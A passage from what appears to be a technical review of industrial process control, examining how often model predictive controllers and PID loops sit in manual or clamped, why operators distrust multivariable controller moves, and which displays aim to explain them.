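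Solomon is a better judge than most because it doesn't depend on selling controllers. But it sells the results to participants, and it advertises savings in its public summary without giving the share of controllers that are on. Participation is also voluntary, and companies that pay to compare their control systems with competitors' probably maintain them better than average, so even the full results might overstate controller use across the industry.

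Individual companies have the data. Studebaker's *RTO pulls profit from polyethylene* describes a petrochemical plant whose support team reports weekly and monthly on the controllers' uptime, performance and model quality. Vargan and colleagues' 2024 study also used a refinery's own records, but for only one column. The industry lacks a way to combine such records across companies, and no independent, audited sample supports any of the percentages in the table at the start of this section.

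Such a sample wouldn't have to be very large. If about 30 percent of controllers were off, a random sample of 200 would normally give an estimate within six or seven percentage points of the true figure. The sample would need to be somewhat larger if the controllers came from only a few sites, because controllers at one site share the same engineers and managers. It would be harder to get a list of every controller each site had ever commissioned, including the failed ones, and to set a common rule for which limits count as clamps.

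### What range the evidence supports

Controllers that a reasonably well-staffed site still maintains plausibly average 75 to 90 percent uptime. The Shell and Solomon averages fall within that range, and McKinsey's 80 percent threshold suggests that its consultants see similar uptime at plants they consider healthy.

A reasonable estimate is that 10 to 30 percent of all installed controllers, including abandoned ones, are off at a given time. The low end assumes that Shell's survey included abandoned controllers, and the high end is Desborough and Miller's upper limit. The share can be far higher at individual sites, as it was at McKinsey's paper mill, but nobody has shown that such sites are typical.

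The share of controllers that are either off or clamped too tightly to be useful must be higher, and could be as much as 60 percent. This estimate can't be narrowed much because the only industry-wide figure for clamping is Desborough and Miller's "similar number". The main figures behind these ranges are more than twenty years old, and the public material from Solomon and McKinsey doesn't show whether use has risen or fallen since.

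## Single control loops left in manual

Operators left simple controllers in manual long before anyone sold MPC. In manual, a regulatory loop stops calculating and its valve stays where the operator puts it. Wrist (1969), in *The Future of Process Control in the Paper Industry*, recalled that before the 1960s paper mills had automatic controllers on very few variables and ran many of those controllers in manual much of the time. Wrist, who worked for the papermaker Mead, said the average mill's instruments were not reliable or accurate enough to encourage operators to trust them. Computers did no better at first. In 1961 a mill installed the first digital control computer on a paper machine, with much publicity, and quietly gave it up two years later.

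Single loops are much easier to count than MPCs. A plant may have thousands of them, nearly all using the same algorithm, and the control system records each one's mode. Surveys of single loops are therefore far larger than any survey of MPCs, though they come mostly from companies that sell monitoring software or tuning services.

### The 1993 figures

In 1993, David Ender, president of Techmation, claimed that a typical plant ran more than 30 percent of its PID controllers in manual, and that 65 percent were badly tuned or deliberately made less responsive to hide another fault. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights into control loop performance* (Nash, 2020) says Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants, but calls his findings anecdotal because the software to analyze large numbers of loops didn't yet exist. His figures may be too high for the industry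 as a whole, since plants that bring in a specialist to work on their loops probably have worse loops than most.

Bialkowski, whose firm EnTech audited pulp and paper mills, also published his findings in 1993. Pulp and Paper Canada reports that EnTech found nearly 80 percent of mill loops made the process more variable. Later writers who cite the two 1993 papers together usually give the figure as more than 30 percent. The magazine also reports that more than half the causes involve control valves, but it attributes 30 percent to poor valve maintenance and 30 percent to poor tuning, which isn't a valve fault.

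Even the lower figure affects how to interpret a count of loops in manual, because an operator improves the product by putting a loop in manual if it makes a flow less steady than a fixed valve would. Emerson's *Digital Measurement Dynamics* reports that EnTech's audits identified loops that cycled in automatic as a major cause of unstable production, and sometimes traced the cycling to the measuring equipment.

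The 30 percent figure has circulated for years. Automation World's *Measure First to Improve Control System Performance* (2014) put 20 to 30 percent of a typical plant's controls in manual, or 600 to 900 loops in a refinery with 3,000. A Siemens leaflet gives "about one third" and cites unnamed studies. Process Industry Informer presented 30 percent of loops in manual and more than 30 percent increasing variability as the results of a survey of hundreds of production lines, but both numbers match those that writers attribute to the 1993 papers. Agreement among these figures is weak evidence, because some of them are probably the same figure repeated.

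### What Honeywell and Eastman counted

Honeywell's sample was much better documented. Desborough and Miller report ratings for 26,000 PID controllers, which Honeywell collected over two years from many continuous process industries:

| Rating | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% | At most minor deviations |
| Acceptable | 16% | At most minor deviations |
| Fair | 22% | Generally too sluggish or oscillating |
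| Poor | 10% | Generally too sluggish or oscillating |
| Open loop | 36% | In manual, or output stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data |

The 36 percent includes controllers that operators had not rejected. If the de-ethanizer's steam valve is fully open and the flow stays below its setpoint for a third of the record, Honeywell's method classes the loop as open, even though it is in automatic and nobody has touched it. The category also includes loops that are normally open, such as a bypass that a plant uses only during start-up. Desborough and Miller say that many of the loops in manual were obsolete or couldn't run in automatic because of an operating problem.

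Desborough and Miller don't explain why the 36 percent is higher than their other figure, the almost 30 percent of loops not under automatic control, but stuck outputs may be the reason. Their paper also contains a survey of 11,600 controllers at 18 sites, which is easy to confuse with the larger sample. That survey found that about 97 percent of the controllers used PID, but didn't measure how well they worked.

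The most useful check on the published figures comes from a plant owner, Eastman Chemical, which built its own monitoring system after deciding that Honeywell's service cost too much and suited too few of its control systems. *A practical approach for large-scale controller performance assessment, diagnosis, and improvement* (Paulonis and Cox, 2002) describes the results from more than 14,000 loops in 40 plants. About 30 percent were in manual at any given time, in line with the published figures, but the vast majority of these were in manual for reasons other than poor performance. Some belonged to processes that weren't running, or to operating modes that didn't need them. Others were "dummy" controllers that only held data, or leftovers from before a process change.

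If "vast majority" means nine in ten, only about 3 percent of Eastman's loops were in manual because of poor performance. Paulonis and Cox don't give the exact share, and they caution that Eastman may not be typical. But their harmless explanation for the manual loops deserves some weight, because they had no monitoring product to sell and an embarrassing figure would have helped justify their project.

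Many loops in automatic also had problems. Eastman rated roughly 9,000 such loops and found 31 percent fair and 10 percent poor. Temperature loops did worst, with 43 percent fair and 16 percent poor, while only 3 percent of flow loops were poor. Half the loops in Honeywell's sample, excluding those running open loop, were fair or poor.

### Whether fewer loops are in manual now

Nash's 2020 article reports data from 116 plants that use monitoring software from Control Station, the company he runs. In those plants, 14 percent of loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5 percent were occasionally outside it. He compares this with Ender's 30 percent and concludes that manufacturers have improved considerably.

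Some of that drop comes from defining a loop's normal mode as the one its engineers intended. A start-up bypass that is normally in manual would count as normal, and so would a loop with its valve stuck fully open, provided it was in the intended mode. In one respect the measure is stricter than a count of loops in manual, because a loop in automatic would also count as abnormal if it should be taking its setpoint from another controller.

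Nash's figures also cover a period, while Eastman's 30 percent is for a single moment. If the 14 percent were never in normal mode, the 5 percent were out of it half the time, and the rest never left it, about 16.5 percent of loops would be out of normal mode at any moment. That is roughly half of Eastman's figure, but Eastman's included idle and abandoned loops, which Control Station's customers might never have connected to the software. Nash doesn't say how the plants chose which loops to monitor.

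The choice of plants is a bigger problem, because all 116 had bought software designed to find loops in the wrong mode. Such plants probably also have someone whose job is to repair those loops, and the software gives that person a list. After monitoring began, one Eastman area repaired or replaced hardware on about 40 of its roughly 400 loops, and cut its off-grade production from control-related causes by 53 percent in a year. If monitoring helps that much, the 116 plants can't represent plants without it. However, Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2016) note in *The current state of control loop performance monitoring* that organizational problems and poor access to data can undermine the software's use.

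Nash's figures suggest less progress in tuning than in mode. He found that 20 percent of controllers needed tuning and another 25 percent had only fair tuning, for a total of 45 percent. Eastman rated 41 percent of its loops in automatic as fair or poor, and Honeywell's data imply about 50 percent. The scales differ, and Nash's covers tuning alone, but these numbers don't suggest a large improvement.

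Control Station has since assembled a bigger dataset. In *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, Rice (2026) describes tens of thousands of loops at nearly 200 plants but doesn't give the share in manual. He says loops that staff thought were fine were often in the wrong mode, stuck at a limit or failing to track their setpoints. The company's award announcement (Control Station, 2026) names a Braskem plant in West Virginia as the best of more than 150 sites but doesn't give the average.

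Control Station's *Overall Controller Effectiveness (OCE) Calculator*, a sales tool that cites data from more than 150 plants, does give percentages. It displays 73.9 percent of time in normal mode, 68.2 percent not stuck at a limit and 65.8 percent with acceptable error. The company doesn't say whether these are averages or just the form's default values. If they are averages, loops were out of normal mode 26 percent of the time, which is higher than is consistent with the 2020 data and close to Ender's old figure.

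The company's marketing also casts doubt on how much has improved. Control Station's *Control Loop Performance Monitoring in Oil & Gas* says that 30 to 60 percent of loops in a typical plant underperform at any given time. This doesn't contradict Nash outright, because a loop can underperform without being in manual. Fewer loops may well be in manual than in 1993, since instruments and control systems have improved, but the published data can't show it.

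### Why operators put a loop in manual

Sticking valves are one of the most common faults. Suppose the de-ethanizer needs 12.0 t/h of steam and the valve is resting where it passes 11.8. The controller gradually raises its signal, but friction, which engineers call stiction, holds the valve stem still. When the force is large enough, the stem jumps and the flow rises to 12.2. The controller then lowers its signal until the stem jumps back, and the flow can cycle like this for months. If the operator switches to manual when the flow is at 11.8, it stays there, slightly too low but steady.

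Tuning can't cure stiction, and a quick inspection may miss it. When Eastman's system flagged a reactor temperature loop, a mechanic first judged that the valve "looks OK". A full test during a shutdown showed that the control signal had to reverse by about 8 percent of its range before the valve responded. An operator who reports such a valve may well hear that nothing is wrong with it.

Maintenance can also cause the fault. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team went from valve to valve looking for leaks and tightened the packing around the stems. Weeks later operators complained that the loops were sluggish and oscillating, so the control engineer had a technician loosen it.

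Estimates vary on how many loops have valve trouble. Ender's article cited tests of 31 valves from one system, which found too much friction in 11 of the valves. Nash, who rightly dismisses that sample as too small, found excessive stiction in 5 percent of loops. Desborough and Miller blame valves for about a third of the loops rated fair or poor, or roughly 11 percent of their whole sample.

Bad tuning can look much like a faulty valve from the control room. At the Engen refinery in Durban, engineers tested the valves on seven problem loops. All seven valves failed the usual standard, but only three had a problem that limited the loop. Retuning alone fixed the other four loops. A controller that reacts too strongly overshoots its setpoint and then overcorrects, while one that reacts too weakly lets errors persist until the operator loses patience and moves the valve by hand.

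Tuning that suits one production rate may not suit another. When a heater runs at half its usual flow, a given amount of extra steam raises the temperature about twice as much, so a controller tuned for full flow may start to oscillate. Nash says large changes in rate routinely cause loops to end up in manual when nobody adjusts the controller to match.

Desborough and Miller describe how this can happen between shifts. On a cool night, an operator retunes a controller for maximum throughput and doesn't tell the day shift, which is trying to save energy. The day operator gets a series of alarms, puts the loop in manual and spends the rest of the shift adjusting it by hand. Eastman responded to this kind of problem by emailing staff a daily list of tuning changes. Paulonis and Cox observe that people often try retuning first because it is cheap, although the fault usually lies elsewhere.

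Faulty sensors leave the operator with less choice. If a flow meter sticks at a reading below the setpoint, the error never goes away, so the controller keeps opening the valve until it is fully open or someone takes over. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* (2014) names worn sensors and sticky valves as reasons why staff lose confidence in automatic control, and adds that manual may look safer to poorly trained staff. Nash says operators also switch critical or dangerous loops to manual near a limit, and commonly tell him they feel safer when they are in control. Some switch to manual until a large disturbance passes.

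### What an MPC loses when a loop is in manual

A loop in manual does not act on the setpoints the MPC writes to it, so the MPC loses that MV. If the loop controls steam flow, for example, the flow may still drift as the supply pressure changes, and the MPC then has to correct for the drift with its remaining MVs.

Leaving the de-ethanizer's steam valve in manual costs $580 an hour. With both loops available, the optimizer could add 30 t/h of feed and 1 t/h of steam, for a gain of $880 an hour. With the steam valve in manual and its flow constant, each extra t/h of feed adds 0.02 points of ethane that nothing can remove. The ethane limit then allows only 10 t/h more feed, worth $300 an hour.

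The controller also becomes harder for operators to accept. When a lighter feed raised the ethane by 0.3 points, the full controller added some steam and cut the feed by 5 t/h. With only the feed to adjust, it has to cut 15 t/h. An operator who put the steam valve in manual because it was sticking now sees a feed cut three times as large, and may switch off the MPC as well.

Large controllers are especially likely to have at least one loop unavailable. If each loop under a ten-MV controller had a 14 percent chance of being out of its normal mode, and the loops were independent, all ten would be available only 22 percent of the time. If the chance were 30 percent, all ten would be available only 3 percent of the time. Real controllers should do better, since engineers usually repair the loops under an MPC before commissioning it, but one bad valve can still make the most valuable MV unavailable.

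An MPC can also lose control of a loop that is in automatic. Control Station describes staff who distrust an outdated MPC model and switch the loops to plain automatic, where each holds a setpoint that the operator types in. The loops work well in this mode, and a count of loops in manual wouldn't include them.

Loops that remain connected can also seriously impair an MPC. In *Control loops*, written for ABB, which sells loop-monitoring software, Horch (2005) says that MPC relies heavily on the loops beneath it working satisfactorily. The step tests used to build an MPC's model record how the column responds through those loops. If a valve later begins to stick, the steam no longer follows its setpoint as the model predicts, and the MPC's corrections can add to the cycling.

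BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had this kind of trouble on a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In 1998 the temperatures in one reactor began to oscillate, and the oscillation spread through the unit. Desborough and Miller report that the temperature MPC was often up against all its limits, and that an optimizer meant to maximize the feed couldn't run safely. An assessment found that four key PID controllers were badly tuned. Engineers retuned them, updated a small fraction of the MPC's models and changed some temperature limits, after which the feed optimizer ran again and throughput rose. Because they made all these changes together, we can't tell how much the four loops contributed. But the case does show that faults in the layer below can keep an MPC at its limits, even if no operator has clamped it.

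## Why a multivariable controller's moves look wrong to operators

Operators also switch off controllers that are working correctly. Even with every valve, sensor and model in order, an MPC can cut the feed, overdry a sheet of paper or lower a reactor's temperature for a reason nobody in the control room can see. Many of these surprises come from the steady-state optimizer, because its target for one MV depends on the limits of all the other variables.

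### How a limit on steam can cut the feed

The optimizer solves a linear program each time the controller runs. Elnawawi and colleagues write it in a form that is common in industry:

- Minimize the sum of cost × change over all the MVs.
- The change in each CV equals the sum of gain × change over all the MVs.
- Every MV and CV must stay between its low and high limits.

An MV's cost is the profit the plant loses when that MV rises by one unit. The cost is negative if raising the MV increases profit.

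An invented column with rounder numbers than the de-ethanizer's illustrates how this can go against expectation. Let *F* and *S* be the changes in feed and steam from their present values. A unit of feed earns 3 and a unit of steam costs 1, so the optimizer minimizes −3*F* + *S*, which is the same as maximizing 3*F* − *S*. It has to respect two limits:

- pressure drop: *F* + *S* ≤ 4
- impurity: *F* − 2*S* ≤ 1

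Feed and steam move these two readings in the same directions as they do on the de-ethanizer. At the best point, where the two limits meet (*F* = +3 and *S* = +1), the plant earns 8 more than it does now.

Suppose an operator, to save steam, caps its flow at one unit below the present value, so that *S* can be at most −1. The impurity limit then allows *F* to be at most 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The new solution is *F* = −1 and *S* = −1, and the plant earns 2 less than at present. The controller was about to raise the feed by three units and instead cuts it by one, although nobody changed the feed or its limits.

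The cut looks like a mistake because the pressure drop is well below its limit (*F* + *S* is −2, and the limit is 4). The impurity is at its limit, but the controller normally keeps it there, so it doesn't look alarming either.

The effect of steam on feed also changes direction, depending on which limit is active:

| Steam held at | Highest feed | Limit that stops the feed | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
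| +2 | +2 | Pressure drop | +4 |
| +1 | +3 | Both | +8 |
| 0 | +1 | Impurity | +3 |
| −1 | −1 | Impurity | −2 |

Reducing steam from +2 units to +1 lets the controller add one unit of feed, but reducing it from +1 to 0 forces the controller to remove two. An operator may learn on one shift that less steam means more feed and see the opposite on the next, even though the column and the model are the same.

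Prices can also reverse a move. While impurity is the active limit, each extra unit of steam lets the column take two more units of feed, which earn 3 each. If steam cost 7 a unit, the optimizer would reduce both steam and feed until one of them reached its low limit, because each unit of steam would cost more than the 6 earned from the extra feed. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that an optimizer may minimize an MV with a negative cost, and that engineers have to keep the costs up to date. If someone entered the wrong steam price, the controller could cut the feed to its minimum even though its calculations were correct.

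### Two moistures on a paper machine

A multivariable controller may also push one measurement off target deliberately to improve another. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine, which uses steam to dry a moving sheet. One loop adjusts the steam pressure in dryer section 4 to control the sheet's moisture at the size press, which treats the paper's surface partway along the machine. A second loop adjusts the pressure in section 5 to control the moisture at the reel, where the machine winds up the finished paper.

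A disturbance then pushes both moistures off target. The first loop returns the size press moisture to its setpoint. The second loop raises the steam pressure in section 5 to its high limit, but the reel moisture stays off target.

Once section 5 is at its limit, an MPC uses section 4 to dry the sheet more than the size press needs, so the moisture at the size press falls below its setpoint and the reel moisture gets closer to the reel setpoint.

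Suppose the sheet is 1.0 point too wet at the reel, and each extra point of drying at the size press lowers the moisture at the reel by half a point. A controller that minimizes the sum of the squared errors will overdry the sheet at the size press by 0.4 points. This reduces the reel's error to 0.8 points and the sum of squares from 1.00 to 0.80. If engineers give the reel's squared error four times the weight, the controller will overdry the sheet at the size press by a full point, which halves the reel's error.

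Forbes and colleagues expect that some operators will understand this immediately but many won't. To someone used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted, because the size press moisture fell below its setpoint and stayed there. They add that a larger controller is much harder to understand. They don't report asking operators about the example, so their expectation rests on experience with MPC.

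They also say that some operators may leave everything to the MPC instead of switching it off, and blame it for every problem with the process.

### One handle for each variable

Operators who have run a unit by hand know which handle they use for each reading. On the feed-and-steam column, they might raise the feed until the pressure drop is near its limit, and add steam if the product is impure. This method is sensible, but operators who rely on it will wrongly predict the controller's moves when someone caps the steam.

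With less steam, the pressure drop falls, so an operator who pairs feed with pressure drop expects the feed to go up. Two single loops would raise it to +5. The impurity would then reach 5 − 2 × (−1) = 7, above its limit of 1. Once someone noticed the bad product, they would cut the feed by six units to −1, the value the MPC had already set.

Several researchers think this mismatch explains why operators switch MPC off. *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) says that MPC may not fit the single-loop control operators find intuitive, so they can come to regard it as a black box. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) describes an operator on an upstream unit whose controller is responding to downstream variables. The operator may think a correct controller is faulty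 and switch it off, which moves the plant away from its best operating point and adds to the operator's work.

The explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than the number of papers suggests. Ranjan and Kaisare give the same explanation in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*, but they take it from Forbes and colleagues. They also note that few studies have tried to measure operators' difficulties with MPC.

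Engineers also pair each critical CV with the MV that normally controls it when they commission a controller, and Elnawawi and colleagues recommend these pairs as a benchmark for normal operation. But the pairs hold only while the same limits are active. If an MV reaches a limit, the optimizer has to use another MV to control the paired CV.

This happened at the Burnaby Refinery in September 2019, on the same cracking unit as the feed cut described earlier. The unit cracks oil in a vertical pipe called the riser, using hot catalyst that circulates between a reactor and a regenerator. The controller normally holds the target for the riser's outlet temperature at its upper limit, but the target dropped repeatedly over about 14 hours.

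The controller changed the riser temperature to maintain the pressure drop across the valve that feeds catalyst into the riser. An upset had brought this pressure drop down to its low limit, and if it falls too far, oil vapor can flow backward into the regenerator and may explode. The controller could adjust the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, the riser temperature or the feed rate. The pressure difference was already at its upper limit, and the costs that engineers had set when they designed the controller made the riser temperature the next choice.

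An operator who saw only the temperature might well have tried to restore it. That would have prevented the controller from using the temperature to keep oil out of the regenerator.

### Why the gains in the model can mislead

An operator or engineer may not find the reason for a move in the controller's table of gains, because the table gives the effect of each MV on each CV when every other MV stays still, and the controller moves several MVs together. Engineers therefore recalculate the gains for whichever limits are active, a step called partial pivoting. They invert the block of gains that links the free MVs to the CVs at their limits, which gives those MVs as functions of the limits.

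On the feed-and-steam column, let *P* be the pressure-drop limit and *I* the impurity limit. With both limits active, the result is:

- *F* = ⅔*P* + ⅓*I*
- *S* = ⅓*P* − ⅓*I*

Setting *P* to 4 and *I* to 1 gives the original answer, +3 and +1. If an operator raises the pressure-drop limit by one unit, the feed rises by two-thirds of a unit.

After the operator caps the steam, only the impurity limit and the cap are active, and the formula for the feed changes to *F* = *I* + 2*S*, which no longer includes the pressure-drop limit. An operator who tries to recover production by raising that limit, which worked the day before, will get no extra feed.

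Elnawawi and colleagues note that a recalculated gain can be zero, as here, or have the opposite sign from the gain in the table. When the sign is reversed, the MV moves the opposite way from what the table suggests. Engineers spend a lot of time checking for this when they design a controller.

They use a small invented problem with two MVs to show how clamping can reverse a move. Tightening a limit on an added CV shifts the best corner, so one MV has to move in the opposite direction. They suggest that on a real plant the result could be a feed cut or higher steam use. They use the Burnaby controller to show how large the search for such a cause can be. They didn't trace either Burnaby incident to a clamp, so the refinery data show that distant limits cause surprising moves but don't include a reversal caused by an operator's clamp.

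### Finding the reason for a move

*Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) describes how an investigation typically starts. An operator calls the control engineer to ask why the MPC has dropped the production rate, and the engineer doesn't know. The engineer looks up the CVs affected by that MV, then checks whether each measurement is right, is at a limit or has been clamped by someone. If none of this explains the move, the engineer looks at the other MVs that affect the same CVs, and so on.

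*Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) works through such a search on an invented controller with three MVs and four CVs. The search starts with a CV that has fallen from its usual upper limit. It moves to the only MV that affects this CV, then to a second CV affected by the same MV, a second MV, a third CV and finally a third MV, which is clamped at its low limit. The cause is five steps from the symptom, and the search covers all seven variables.

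A real controller has many more branches. At Burnaby, a single variable can be linked to about 30 others. Each of the controller's more than 100 variables has a measurement, a target and two limits, so an engineer may have to plot over 400 lines. Lim and colleagues say that troubleshooting takes hours or days, but the operator can restore the feed in minutes by switching the controller off.

The operator also can't assume that the controller's moves are correct. Ranjan and Kaisare point out that an MPC's correct moves can be hard to understand, but that during failures and disturbances its moves can be completely inappropriate, and the operator then has to override them. A bad model or a forgotten manual step can also cause a wrong move. At Burnaby, for instance, software estimates the ethane in the de-ethanizer's product from temperature and pressure, and adjusts the estimate to match a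 gas chromatograph's analysis of samples. When the chromatograph is out of service, the operator has to remove the adjustment by hand. If nobody does, Elnawawi explains, the estimate can reach a limit that the real ethane content hasn't reached, and the controller will start moving other MVs in response. On the console, a feed cut made for this reason would look much the same as a justified one.

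Staff at the refinery told Elnawawi that incorrect clamps and instrument problems were everyday issues. Elnawawi writes that these problems come up much more often than mismatches between the model and the plant. This is only one refinery's experience, but it suggests that operators could often correct the cause of a strange move if the display made it easy to find.

Sometimes the controller calculates correctly and the operator is still right to object. People choose the ranking that decides which limits the controller relaxes first, and Elnawawi quotes a 1998 account of one way to do this. Engineers ask operators and managers how far each CV could go past its limit before they would consider it a crisis. If they would worry equally about a pressure drop 5 kPa over its limit and ethane 0.5 points over its limit, the optimizer treats 1 kPa as equivalent to 0.1 points.

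Those answers can go out of date. The plant may have a new customer with a stricter ethane specification, or a column may now flood earlier than it used to. Boder similarly distinguishes cases where the controller is right and operators need training from cases where its priorities need to change because operators know something it doesn't include. An engineer who assumes that every surprised operator needs training will miss the cases where the controller's priorities need to change.

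### The MPC Elucidator

The best-known attempt to make MPC easier to understand is Honeywell's MPC Elucidator display. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (*The MPC elucidator*, 2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of the judgments a job requires and the information people need to make them. They concluded that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor, diagnose or adjust the controller.

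The older screens appear in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, lecture notes that use the project as a case study. One page describes a single CV, the temperature of a catalyst bed, in about 30 fields. It shows the operator the current temperature (579.3), the controller's predicted steady value (581.36) and the limits (400 and 600). Tuning weights and scaling factors that matter mainly to an engineer surround these numbers. The gains are on a separate page, in a grid of 15 CVs by 11 inputs.

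The Elucidator has an overview page with alerts and a summary, and it replaces many of the numbers with a small graphic for each variable. The graphic marks the current value against two sets of limits, the operator's own and the engineers' hard limits. It also indicates:

- whether the value is close to the operator's limit or beyond it
- whether a valve is fully open or fully closed
- whether the optimizer is trying to maximize the variable, minimize it or return it to a preferred value

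Showing operator limits and hard limits in the same graphic should make a clamp much easier to spot. On the feed-and-steam column, the steam graphic would show the current value at an operator limit well inside the hard limit, and the feed graphic would be marked "maximize" while the feed was falling. An operator who saw both would have good reason to suspect the steam cap, although the graphics wouldn't prove that it caused the drop in feed.

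The design also includes recent trends for each variable, a log and a what-if function. The what-if function is probably the most useful for a case like the steam cap. If the operator could enter the cap and see a feed change of −1 before applying it, the move would not come as a surprise.

The published evidence that the Elucidator works is weak. Guerlain and colleagues present it as a design case study and conclude that a good interface can significantly reduce the complexity of operating advanced automation and improve people's understanding of it. Their summary gives no scores, times or comparison with the old screens. Elnawawi reports that the designers consulted end users extensively, which can improve a design but doesn't show whether operators diagnose problems faster or leave the controller on for longer. Neither Elnawawi's review of the project nor the MIT notes mentions a test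 of either outcome.

People in the industry told Elnawawi that companies had not adopted the Elucidator as widely as expected, but the companies' reasons aren't recorded. According to Elnawawi, its designers acknowledged that users may find some graphics harder to read than others and that a single picture may not be able to show so many relationships.

### Displays since 2002

Later work has focused on showing which limits are active and which of them to change. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, a method ExxonMobil patented in 2011 calculates which limits an operator should adjust to return the optimizer to the right targets. On the feed-and-steam column, it would presumably identify the steam cap. Raising the cap by one unit allows two more units of feed, for a net gain of 5.

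Lim and colleagues searched the literature for a display that would help them at Burnaby, found only the Elucidator, and built two displays of their own. The first is a colored map of the controller's gains, in which green means an MV raises a CV, red means the MV lowers the CV, and white means there is no direct effect. Users can sort and filter the map, which the team adapted from open-source software for viewing biological data. It leaves out the size of each gain because the team considered direction more important for troubleshooting.

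An engineer can't predict which way the feed will move from a map that shows only the signs of the gains. With the steam capped at −0.4 instead of −1, the highest feed on the invented column would be +0.2, a small increase instead of a cut, even though the signs are the same in both cases.

The second display, the Dynamic Constraint Map, has a row for each variable, with time running from left to right. The color of each cell shows whether the variable was free, at its upper limit or at its lower limit, with further colors for variables that were out of service or whose limits the controller had given up. An engineer marks the period when the controller misbehaved and hides every row that didn't change color. For the Burnaby feed cut, this left about 30 of the 108 variables. Plots of those 30 then showed the surge in the de-ethanizer's pressure drop.

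Elnawawi and colleagues say this process isolates the key variables in a few minutes. They demonstrate it on two past incidents and report informal feedback from plant engineers, but acknowledge that they did no formal usability study. They also didn't time engineers with and without the map, so the time saved over the usual hours or days is their own estimate.

The map could also hide an old clamp. Suppose an operator capped the steam last week, and it has been at the cap ever since. A change in the feed's composition today makes the cap matter for the first time, and the controller cuts production. The engineer would filter out the steam's row because it has been the same color all week. The researchers advise going back to the hidden variables if necessary, but in this case the most important one would be among them.

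Both Burnaby displays mainly help engineers investigate incidents. Using them takes some knowledge of the process and several manual steps, which is too slow for an operator on a night shift who needs a shorter answer.

The newest proposals try to generate that answer automatically. Pathak and colleagues calculate how much each input contributed to each MPC move, using methods developed to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. They tested the method on a simulated stirred tank and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. They expect the explanations to increase operators' trust but don't describe a trial with operators.

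A list of contributions may not give an operator the explanation they need. For the feed cut on the invented column, such a list might correctly put impurity at the top, but the operator still wouldn't know what to do. "Without the steam cap, the feed would go up by three units" is more useful, because the operator can change the cap. The controller can produce that sentence from information it already has, by solving the linear program again without the cap.

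### Whether a better display keeps controllers on

As of 2026, nobody appears to have shown that any of these displays increases the use of MPC. The evidence for them is a task analysis, consultation with users, informal comments, and demonstrations on past incidents or simulations. Forbes and colleagues also recommend showing operators the controller's predictions and highlighting active limits, but this is advice from practice, and they give no before-and-after figures.

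Simulators could help fill the gap. Ranjan and Kaisare built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, where an MPC adjusts the temperature setpoints and an operator can intervene. The simulator shows a table of the MPC's actions, much like the older commercial screens, and records every keystroke and mouse click. Ranjan, Das and colleagues later published the testbed as a journal article, *A testbed for studying the interactions between human operators and advanced control systems* (2023). Researchers could give half the participants the table and the other half a constraint display, then compare how often each group overrides a correct move.

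How often each group overrides an incorrect move would also matter. A display that persuaded operators to leave the controller on after a sensor had failed would raise the service factor but make the plant run worse. Understanding the move would have given an operator a strong reason to leave it alone in the riser case, and a good reason to step in when the steam price was wrong.

A plant could run a similar test on a working unit. If two of its four shift crews used the new display for six months, engineers could compare their switch-offs and limit changes with those of the other two. The two groups wouldn't be fully independent, because each crew inherits the limits the last one set and operators talk at handover. Even so, the test would give stronger evidence than any published so far.

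Another option is to make the controller easier to understand. Forbes and colleagues suggest dividing a large MPC into several smaller ones that have little effect on each other. Operators can judge a small controller's behavior more easily, and if they switch one off, the others keep working. But separate controllers can't trade off limits between them. Splitting the feed-and-steam column this way would bring back the two single loops that raise the feed to +5 and spoil the product. The division works only where parts of the process have little effect on each other, but at Burnaby the feed to the whole unit depended on a column far downstream.

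## How a working controller deteriorates and is left off

Some of the moves operators object to are wrong. A controller can run well for a year and then start making bad moves, even though nobody has altered its software, because the plant has changed since the step tests on which its model is based.

Most of these changes are ordinary. Heat exchangers foul, catalyst ages, a different crude oil arrives, or the unit runs at a lower rate. The plant's goals can change too. Shook's 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal describes a plant that used to sell everything it could make and now runs at reduced rates to save on operating costs. The optimizer then pushes the plant against different constraints, which leaves different manipulated variables free, but the controller still has models and tuning from full-rate operation.

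The controller may never have been tried at that combination of limits. Darby and colleagues say that commissioning typically takes two to three weeks, which is long enough to see only some combinations. Some occur only at certain times of year, and by then the engineers who built the controller may have left.

### From a missed prediction to a clamp

A controller can absorb quite large errors in a single gain. In the de-ethanizer's model, 1 t/h more steam lowers the ethane by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the ethane is at 1.2 percent and the controller wants it at 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it uses only steam, makes the whole correction at once and waits for the result. The outcome depends on what the steam really does:

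| True effect of 1 t/h more steam | Ethane after each correction (%) | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.10, 1.05, 1.03 | Sluggish |
| −0.4 | 1.00 | As designed |
| −0.6 | 0.90, 1.05, 0.98 | Overshoots, then settles |
| −0.8 | 0.80, 1.20, 0.80 | Cycles indefinitely |
| −1.0 | 0.70, 1.45, 0.33 | Cycles more and more widely |

A column running at about half its usual rate could plausibly fall in the fourth row, because the same steam acts on half as much liquid. Real controllers spread a correction over many smaller moves, so they can tolerate more model error. Kano and Ogawa write that MPC stays stable with errors of about 50 percent in the model's parameters, but they cite no test for this. The users they surveyed were less confident. When the questionnaire asked about general problems with MPC, the most common answer (26 percent) was low robustness against model error.

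An operator who sees the ethane cycling can stop it by narrowing the limits on steam, but this makes the underlying model error harder to find. Engineers no longer see the cycling that might have led them to check the model, and steam that hardly moves produces no data on its current gain. The error can then persist until someone runs a new test.

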